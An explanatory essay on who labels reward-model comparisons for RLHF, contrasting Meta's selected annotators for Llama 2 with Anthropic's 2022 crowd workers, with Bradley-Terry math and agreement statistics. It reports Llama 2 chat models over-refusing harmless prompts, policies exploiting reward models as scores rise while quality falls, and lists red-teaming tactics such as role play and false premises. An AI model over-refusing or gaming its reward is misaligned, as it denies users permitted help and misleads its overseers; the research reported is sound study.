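# Trained annotators or crowd workers for reward-model data, with Llama 2 as the main case

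## How human comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number rating how good the answer is. Chatbot developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes an AI model, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to language models, including ChatGPT, which made the method widely known.

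The reward model's scores replace human judgement for the rest of training, so it matters whose judgement the model learns from. For its 2023 Llama 2 chat models, Meta used annotators who had passed tests based on the company's guidelines. Anthropic relied on lightly vetted crowd workers for an early assistant in 2022.

### From example answers to reinforcement learning

A language model trained only on web text tends to continue a question rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of unrelated web pages. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on example answers, so it imitates the form of a helpful reply.

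To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, though comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily.

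The reward model starts as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. Its builders replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one score. They then train the model on the comparisons.

In the last step, the language model is called the policy, the usual term for a model trained to earn reward. It writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps towards higher scores. A deduction from the reward, called the KL penalty and weighted by β, grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. People have finished their work by this point, but whatever the reward model learned from them, good or bad, affects how it scores every answer the policy writes.

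Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than score them because Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores. It is also easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. But a comparison is only relative. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that both answers may be wrong and the annotator still has to pick one.

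### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden strength p, a positive number, and takes the chance that an annotator prefers A to B to be A's share of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

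Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number. So write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Chess players will recognise the idea: Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

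Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Maximising a probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, so the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer and contains a mistake. A half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses A and 1.31 if the annotator chooses B.

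The slope of the loss determines how much each vote changes the gap between two scores. When A scores 1 point above B, a vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the total forces are 73 × 0.27 in one direction and 27 × 0.73 in the other. These cancel, so the gap stays at 1. If 90 chose A, the gap would settle near 2.2, so its size reflects how the annotators split.

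A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point before reinforcement learning, and they used the average score of the example answers their annotators had written.

The loss also doesn't account for who made each choice. A split of 73 to 27 could come from careless clicking or from two groups with different tastes, and the reward model would learn the same gap in scores either way. This is a limitation because users want different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may want the detailed answer that another finds too wordy. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form "not a law of nature" but a useful approximation.

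In the plain formula, the chance of a wrong choice approaches zero as the gap between the two rewards grows, but tired people sometimes press the wrong button even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which capped the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

### Who the annotators are

The term "in-house", often contrasted with "crowdsourced" in descriptions of preference data, covers three separate things: who employs the annotators, who writes their guidelines, and how much selection and training they get. The last two matter most for the reward model. In-house data are therefore best understood as comparisons that a developer collects with its own guidelines and checks, whoever employs the annotators.

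InstructGPT's annotators show that workers can be screened and trained without being in-house staff. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a vendor that recruits and manages annotators for developers. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful answers. It wrote detailed instructions for each task, ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room.

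The 2017 experiments also used contractors, who received almost no training. They read one or two sentences about the task and spent three to five seconds on each pair of video clips. That may be enough to judge whether a simulated robot is moving forward. For one task, a robot's backflip, the researchers made the comparisons themselves, completing 900 in less than an hour.

| Group | Who pays them | Who writes the guidelines | Selection and training |
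|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | The developer | The developer | Can be extensive; researchers who label already know the aim |
| Vendor staff | The vendor | Developer and vendor agree on them | Varies with the contract |
| Screened freelancers | The developer or a vendor, by contract | The developer | A test, then onboarding and detailed instructions |
| Open-platform workers | The developer, through the platform | The developer, often briefly | Light vetting, little training |
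| Ordinary users | Nobody | Nobody; users follow their own taste | None |

Trained annotators are people whom a developer or vendor selects with tests, teaches the guidelines and checks for following them. They can come from any of the first three rows. Crowd workers are the open-platform workers. Ordinary users supply comparisons when they choose which of two ChatGPT answers they prefer, or when they vote on Arena, a public website for comparing models.

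Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. Lambert still considers it an open question whether these workers follow the instructions or their own values, so a developer may write excellent guidelines and receive data that doesn't follow them.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on annotators is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two of them choose the same answer. InstructGPT's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is modest given that two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

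Statisticians correct for chance agreement with the formula (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the agreement rate and e is the rate expected by chance. If the software shuffles the order of the answers, each position should win about half the time, so e is about 0.5 and an agreement rate of 72.6% becomes about 0.45.

Agreement between annotators is harder to measure when one label is much more common than the other, as when they flag unsafe answers and few answers are unsafe. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) gives a small example from psychiatry. Two raters looked for a personality disorder in ten patients. Both answered "no" for nine patients and they disagreed on the tenth, so they agreed on 90%.

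Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each label. In an example with ten cases, one rater said "no" every time and the other said it nine times, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. The raters actually agreed on nine of the ten cases, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, which means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

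Gwet's AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that received one of the labels. Here q is 0.95, e is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.89. With two labels, e cannot exceed one half, which keeps AC1 close to the plain agreement rate. A related coefficient, AC2, is for ordered ratings such as a seven-point scale.

AC1 can also mislead. The two raters never agreed that a patient had the disorder, so their score of 0.89 is no evidence that they could. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that a kappa from one dataset cannot be compared with an AC1 from another.

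Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, which limits every measure of agreement. Random error, meaning mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer, lowers agreement, but systematic bias can raise it. Annotators who share a tendency to favour, say, longer or more agreeable answers regardless of quality will make the same mistakes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited a second group of annotators from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. That might mean the test was useless, or that the screened annotators noticed more things to disagree about, and the agreement rates alone cannot show which.

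### Why the answers should come from the current model

In the basic pipeline, annotators compare answers that the fine-tuned model produced before reinforcement learning began. PPO then changes how that model writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual result, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls.

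In an early test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. On the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The labels came from the game's true score, not from people, so they contained no human error that better annotators could have prevented.

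More data of the same kind might not have solved the problem either. Ackermann and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may fail to lead to the best policy. A reward model usually cannot represent human judgement exactly, so training finds the best fit for the answers in the data, which is not the best fit for a different set of answers.

Since new labels are slow and expensive to collect, they propose reweighting the old ones. Each old comparison counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the starting model to write its two answers, and less if not. In their tests on summaries and chatbot answers, this method beat standard PPO. But their guarantee weakens as the largest weights grow, as one would expect, since few old comparisons are relevant if the policy now writes in a way the starting model hardly ever did.

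For language models, there is less direct evidence than practitioners' confidence suggests. Lambert considers comparisons of answers from the current family of models the best kind, but admits that the need for them is "not well documented" and cites *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. *RewardBench 2* trained one policy by PPO against 17 reward models. Results were significantly worse when a reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's or had been trained on different prompts, even if it scored well on the benchmark. This supports the general point about mismatch, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of which model wrote the answers that annotators compared.

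In practice, developers collect comparisons in rounds, training a new reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers. OpenAI did this only in part for InstructGPT, where most comparisons still came from the fine-tuned models. The need for fresh comparisons makes it harder to judge how much the choice of annotators matters. A developer's own dataset may beat a public one because its annotators were better, or because they compared answers from the developer's current model, which crowd workers could also do.

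### Where developers disagree

There are three views on who should make the comparisons. The view behind Llama 2 is that a developer should select people by tests and train them to follow its own guidelines. The view behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant is that lightly vetted crowd workers are good enough, and that the effort of training them is better spent elsewhere. The third view is that AI models should do most of the labelling and people should do a smaller part. Which view is right depends on whether these groups choose different answers, whether their errors average out over many thousands of comparisons, what PPO does to the bias that remains, and how much reliable data costs.

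## Why Meta selected and trained annotators for Llama 2

Meta collected more than a million comparisons to train the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this work in detail, but it never argues against crowd workers or explains why Meta chose the workforce it did. The reasons given here are therefore inferred from how Meta organised the work and from other projects that made similar choices.

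The annotators were probably not Meta employees. Touvron and colleagues write of "vendor-based annotation efforts" for the example answers, and they worked closely with "annotation platforms" while collecting comparisons. They call the comparisons internally collected, but that does not show who paid the annotators. They thank 15 "internal leads" in the acknowledgements for organising annotation and quality control, so at least some supervisors worked at Meta.

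Meta had a practical reason to care who did the work, because its researchers found while fine-tuning the model on example answers that different vendors and platforms led to "markedly different" performance. They also got notably better results when they set aside millions of examples from other organisations' datasets and used far fewer from their own vendors, stopping at 27,540. They publish no figures for either finding, and both concern written answers. In their view, even skilled annotators write very differently but differ less when they compare answers, so the choice of vendor may matter less for comparisons.

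The researchers then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so they moved their annotation effort to comparisons.

### How Meta selected its annotators

Candidates took four tests, which covered writing as well as judging.

| Subject | Tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
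| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the written ones |
| Quality criteria | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Answer writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

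The 31-question test most resembles the comparison work. Members of Meta's team answered the questions first, and a candidate had to match their preferences on at least 27, or 87%. If each question is independent, a candidate who agrees with the team 90% of the time will pass about four times in five, while one who agrees 80% of the time will pass less than one time in four. The test therefore favoured people who already shared the team's judgement or could learn it from the guidelines.

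Meta also had "highly skilled content managers" review annotations before using them for training. They approved an annotation if it was consistent with the earlier conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and broke none of the safety guidelines. They could correct small mistakes themselves, but rejected annotations that needed major changes and wrote feedback on how to improve them.

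These criteria, such as correct spelling, suit a written answer but not a choice between two answers. The managers may have checked the prompts that annotators wrote for comparisons, but Touvron and colleagues describe no step in which a second person repeated or overruled a choice. Most of the quality control they document for comparisons therefore took place before the work began, in the tests and the guidelines.

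### How annotators made the comparisons

Each annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one. This yielded fewer comparisons per prompt than InstructGPT's rankings, but Meta wanted the widest possible range of prompts. Two versions of the model generated the answers, and Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is.

Annotators had to choose one answer and rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The choice alone would not distinguish a near-tie from a clear win.

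Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each. Detailed bomb-making instructions might help the person who asked for them, but they are unsafe under Meta's guidelines. An annotator giving one overall verdict would have to weigh helpfulness against safety, and different annotators would weigh them differently.

For the safety comparisons, annotators tried to write prompts that would make the model give an unsafe answer. The guidelines listed three areas of risk: crime, hateful or harmful activities such as self-harm, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. They also listed ways to attack the model, including false premises, role play, deliberate misspellings and languages other than English. A good answer would first deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks and, if possible, add further information. Meta revised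 the guidelines as it discovered new risks.

Annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety comparisons, the chosen answer was safe and the other was not; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out every comparison where the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer. Some of those choices were presumably mistakes, but others may have reflected considered disagreement with Meta's policy, and leaving them out kept the reward model from learning it.

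Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using its latest chat models to write the answers. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons, the last held 249,356, and all 14 together held 1,418,091. Meta added annotators as the project went on, and the existing ones worked faster as they got used to the task.

The work also became harder. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and more complex ones later, and the average length of a conversation, including the answer, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). As the chat models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. This may be another reason to keep the same annotators, who can learn the guidelines on easy pairs before they judge difficult ones.

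### How Meta used the grades and safety labels

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. A single model would have had to learn both which answer is better and whether a prompt is an attack, and Touvron and colleagues thought the conflict between helpfulness and safety might make this harder. Meta started both reward models from versions of the chat model, because a reward model that lacked information the chat model had learned might reward invented facts that it could not identify as false.

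The usual loss treats every choice alike, however strongly the annotator felt about it. Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the gap between the two scores:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin depends on the grade the annotator gave. Touvron and colleagues tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0).

A half-trained reward model scored the two answers about why the sky is blue 1.2 (A) and 0.2 (B). If an annotator chooses A, the usual loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap with a force of 0.27. If the annotator also marks A as significantly better, the small margin of 1 cancels the existing gap, which raises the loss to 0.69 and the force to 0.5. The large margin of 3 raises them to 2.13 and 0.88. Training therefore pushes the two scores much further apart for strong preferences than for weak ones.

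The margin helped only a little. Accuracy on the helpfulness test set was 62.5% without it, 63.0% with the small version and 62.9% with the large one. For answers that annotators had marked as significantly better, the large margin raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could cause problems later because PPO can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

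A margin makes sense only if annotators use the grades in roughly the same way. If one person's "better" is another's "significantly better", the reward model will learn different score gaps for the same difference in quality. Guidelines and practice can plausibly teach people to use a scale consistently, but Touvron and colleagues do not report how consistently Meta's annotators used theirs.

The safety labels had a larger effect. Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The model's accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe answers it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Much of the benefit thus came from also asking annotators which answers were safe, which crowd workers could do too if they knew what Meta considered unsafe.

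### How well the reward models predicted annotators' choices

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models. Accuracy was how often a model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had chosen, and it depended heavily on how strong the annotator's preference was.

| Annotator's grade for the chosen answer | Helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons | Safety model on safety comparisons |
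|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than chance on near-ties. Their overall average accuracy was close to their accuracy on slight preferences, so close pairs must have made up much of the test set. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for training the policy. That seems reasonable, since misranking two nearly equal answers does little harm.

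The low figures for close pairs could reflect careless annotators, but they could also reflect differences in taste or details that the annotators noticed and the reward models missed. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often two annotators made the same choice. Touvron and colleagues report only that agreement was higher on clear pairs than on close ones.

The Llama 2 paper does give agreement figures for a different task, in which raters judged finished chat models. Three raters compared each pair of answers for helpfulness on a seven-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the two models were closely matched. When raters judged whether single answers were safe, agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95.

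The high agreement on safety ratings may partly reflect that nearly every answer was safe, which makes it easy for raters to agree. Agreement was lower for models that broke the rules more often, such as the open chatbot Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues also do not say whether these raters made any of the training comparisons, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the annotators who did.

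Other models did worse than Meta's reward models on Meta's test sets. A reward model from Open Assistant, an open-source chatbot project, reached 53.8% accuracy on helpfulness and 53.4% on safety, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 58.6% and 58.1%. This might mean that Meta's guidelines led annotators to choices that other models could not predict. But Meta's reward models had also trained on answers from the same chat models that produced the test answers, and Open Assistant's model was far smaller, so the guidelines may explain only part of the difference.

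### The case for training annotators

Annotators cannot apply a developer's policy if they do not know it, and some rules are hard to guess. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected about 360,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness at Peking University. Their guidelines give the example of a chatbot that is asked what happened on January 6th and describes a Ukrainian election. Annotators had to label this answer safe because the error had no bearing on personal safety, the law or morality. They had to label an answer unsafe if it wrongly assured someone that eating 4,000 milligrams of salt was fine.

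The ranking rules were just as particular. When two answers were both safe, annotators had to rank one with advice or legal facts above a bare refusal. When they ranked helpfulness, they had to ignore morality, so a detailed plan for a crime ranked above a vague one. Each rule has a rationale, but sensible people who hadn't read the guidelines would probably break several of them. A reward model trained on their choices would learn a mix of their personal rules instead of the developer's.

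A developer may also want to change what it tells annotators to prioritize. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Such a change works only if annotators follow instructions instead of their own priorities.

Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with OpenAI's researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a cut-off score of 6 out of 7. Finally, they said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The chosen annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, close to the 73% among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. The tasks were different, but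 screened contractors may be about as consistent as the researchers who write the guidelines.

OpenAI also checked whether its reward models were learning individual annotators' quirks. It divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by annotators in the held-out group, so most of what the models learned also applied to other screened annotators.

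In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues call their annotators crowdworkers, but these people were effectively trained annotators. They worked full-time for a vendor and had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. About 70 of roughly 200 candidates qualified.

The researchers rejected every batch the vendor submitted in the first two weeks, and the vendor urgently asked for face-to-face meetings. Annotators and researchers disagreed about whether a factual mistake made an answer harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. Over the next two months, agreement between the two groups rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

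The vendor's staff checked each batch first. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of it and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to inspect a batch before they could reject it. The rule is fairly strict. If the researchers would agree with 85% of all the labels in a batch and sampled 100 of them, the batch would pass only about one time in ten.

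Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the same rule in *Safe RLHF*, a companion project by the same group, so the two papers are not independent evidence that the rule works. They considered two open platforms, Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk (a large marketplace for small online tasks), but say they chose a local data company because it allowed closer oversight, including legal agreements and in-person meetings. It would be hard to reject two weeks of work and then talk through the problems with anonymous workers who might never return.

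### Weaknesses in the case

Meta did not test whether selected annotators produced better reward models than crowd workers would have. A direct test would have had both groups compare the same answers, then trained a separate reward model on each group's choices. Llama 2's chat models improved over five rounds of RLHF, but the amount of data grew at the same time. The reward models were still gaining accuracy from extra comparisons when collection ended, so more comparisons from less carefully chosen people might have brought similar gains.

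Meta also used public datasets to start training its reward models, and kept them because it saw no harm from including them. It hoped they would help the reward models generalize to unfamiliar answers and make them harder for the policy to exploit. The public datasets that Touvron and colleagues list contain about 1.5 million comparisons, slightly more than Meta collected itself. For the helpfulness model, Meta mixed all its own helpfulness comparisons with equal parts of its safety comparisons and public data. For the safety model, it combined all its safety comparisons with all of Anthropic's crowd-labelled harmlessness comparisons, and added about 10% helpfulness data.

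Meta's finished reward models predicted the choices of Anthropic's crowd workers more accurately than those of Meta's own annotators. The helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 63.2% on Meta's, and the safety model scored 74.7% on Anthropic's harmlessness data and 64.5% on Meta's. These gaps don't mean the crowd workers' labels were better, because Meta's conversations were longer and the responses in its later pairs were especially close. The scores show that a reward model can learn consistent patterns from crowd workers' choices, but not whether those are the patterns a developer wants.

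Ji and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison, though for a different purpose. They trained one policy by PPO on Anthropic's public data and another on their own team's overall judgements, which combined helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the small chat model that both policies started from. The policy trained on Anthropic's data won 64.9% of the time on helpfulness and 66.2% on harmlessness, while the one trained on the team's data won 65.1% and 68.6%. Carefully managed annotators thus brought little visible advantage, but the two datasets also contained different prompts and answers, which could have hidden a real difference or produced a false one.

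Besides training, a change to the annotation task raised agreement on BeaverTails. At first, annotators judged an answer's safety and ranked it in a single step. Ji and colleagues then split the task, so that annotators checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm before ranking the answers. They credit this change with an increase of about 15% in agreement during quality checks, and call it a significant factor in the overall improvement.

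Dai and colleagues tested a similar change more directly. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Researchers approved at least 90% of the labels from separate judgements, but less than 80% of those from a single one. Separate questions helped people who had already passed a demanding test, and they might help crowd workers just as much. Meta's separate guidelines may therefore have mattered as much as its selection tests.

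High agreement with researchers can also hide disagreement among annotators. In the larger version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed with each other on whether an answer was safe 81.68% of the time, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. All three rates are below the 88–92% from the quality checks, and the last two are far below it. One possible explanation is that reviewers accept a reasonable label even when they would have chosen a different one. The checks also covered safety labels, on which people agree more easily than on rankings. A 90% acceptance rule therefore does not guarantee that two annotators would rank the same answers the same way.

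Screening may not change every judgement. The second group of InstructGPT annotators, who took no screening test, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did. But GPT-3 was a much weaker model, and screening is more likely to matter when the answers are close in quality or the subject is sensitive.

Finally, annotators who agree with a developer can still be wrong. Meta's 31-question test favoured candidates who shared its team's preferences, including any mistaken ones. Both Peking University papers say that 100% agreement was not required, partly because it might add more of the researchers' own biases to the data. Ji and colleagues also worried that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds gave too narrow a picture of what people prefer. They planned to widen it by recruiting from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which Dai and colleagues had decided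 against using because they wanted closer oversight.

Consistent labels can also reproduce a policy's faults. Touvron and colleagues admit that their safety training sometimes went too far and that users might find the chat models overly cautious. As they added safety data, the models more often refused harmless requests. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. If Meta's guidelines or the amount of safety data caused the excess caution, annotators who followed the guidelines perfectly would not have corrected it.

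## Why Anthropic used lightly vetted crowd workers in 2022

Meta needed annotators who would apply its policy, but Anthropic had much less policy to apply, because its researchers wanted to find out whether RLHF worked and left open how an assistant should behave. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

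Anthropic expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. If that is right, a long rulebook may interfere with the judgement a developer is paying for. Anthropic also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller dataset with more intensive checks, but it never built the smaller dataset to compare.

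### How Anthropic chose its workers

Workers held open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn they wrote a message, read two answers and chose one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

About 80% of the data came from Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic invited only US workers who held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awarded for successful work on a wide range of tasks. The researchers also tried the general and international pools and saw considerably lower quality, though they based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

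Anthropic then reviewed the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data so far. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be better judges of answers. Their writing was also easier to check than their judgments. Anthropic put the best workers on a "select" list and banned a few others for very poor work.

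The select group eventually had about 30 members, roughly half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half made 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. These workers took on more work, and Anthropic paid them per task, which rewarded quick conversations. Anthropic could easily pay by the hour on Upwork, which the researchers found made it easier to encourage very good conversations.

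So Anthropic selected even these crowd workers and gave them some instruction. The researchers talked to the select workers every day on Slack, discussed difficult cases and gave them a page of examples. In one example, a user asks about flights from Dallas to Atlanta and the assistant invents a price of $317. The researchers called this a terrible response and told workers never to reward it. The main difference from Meta is that Anthropic's workers didn't have to match the researchers' preferences to get or keep the work.

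The group's small size weakens the argument from diversity, because if 20 people make most of the comparisons, the reward model mostly learns their tastes. The conversation topics probably varied more than the people did.

A developer would also struggle to recruit the same pool again. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) reports that Amazon has apparently issued no Masters qualifications since 2019, so requiring one excludes workers who joined later.

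### Why Anthropic did not score workers by agreement

Developers often check annotators by including questions that researchers have already answered. This was hard at Anthropic because the answers each worker compared depended on that worker's own messages. Bai and colleagues asked workers to review one another's conversations, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Choosing between answers became harder as conversations grew more sophisticated, so workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower scores. Selecting workers for agreement might have driven away the people Anthropic most wanted to keep.

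The researchers later compared their own choices with the crowd workers' on about 320 comparisons. The two groups chose the same answer about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor agreement. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.26, against 0.45 for InstructGPT's screened annotators, although the InstructGPT figure measures agreement among annotators, rather than with researchers, and on a different set of tasks. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

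One result from the same sample supports using crowd workers. Anthropic trained its largest reward model to predict the workers' choices, yet the model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' own choices did. This would be expected if many of the workers' mistakes were random and partly cancelled out in training. But the model had also been trained earlier on other preference data, which may have helped.

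### What the crowd's comparisons achieved

The crowd made about 162,000 comparisons, roughly a ninth of Meta's total.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, keeping the answers an early reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
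| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Accuracy fell as the answers improved, much as Meta's reward models did worst on close pairs.

The weekly updates depended on getting new comparisons quickly, which suited Mechanical Turk. To test whether the updates helped, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another using about 15,000 comparisons from each row of the table. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that a developer can improve its results by changing which answers people compare, without hiring different people. However, the researchers suspect that their workers also got better during the project, which may explain part of the improvement.

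RLHF improved the larger models' results on almost every standard benchmark, and crowd workers preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the second result because many of the writers' prompts were easy. The judges also came from the same pool of crowd workers whose preferences the assistant was trained on.

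Anthropic's researchers also had a more independent test of the reward model, a set of comparisons they had prepared earlier. The model chose the right answer 86% of the time, while another research team had reported an average human score of 75%. In its three most confident mistakes, it chose the less honest answer. In one, it scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections far above an answer that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written both answers, so they were unlike anything in the training data, but the crowd workers made similar mistakes. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, although their instructions warned them about invented websites. Annotators who had time to check facts, and were required to, would probably have caught more of these errors.

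Early versions of the assistant also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a fault that had little to do with who the workers were. Bai and colleagues trace it partly to the harmlessness task, in which workers picked the worse answer, so the model learned what to avoid but rarely what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Meta's annotators would have left the same gap if they had followed the same instruction.

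### Ordinary users as annotators

The argument for using a crowd also applies to ordinary users who choose between two answers to their own questions. They know what they meant, and often know more about the subject than an annotator would. But they have no particular reason to choose carefully, and a developer cannot plant test questions among theirs to check their choices.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a check that needs no expert to review each choice. The developer takes the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random. Let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and let μ be how often a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model. Then

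P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

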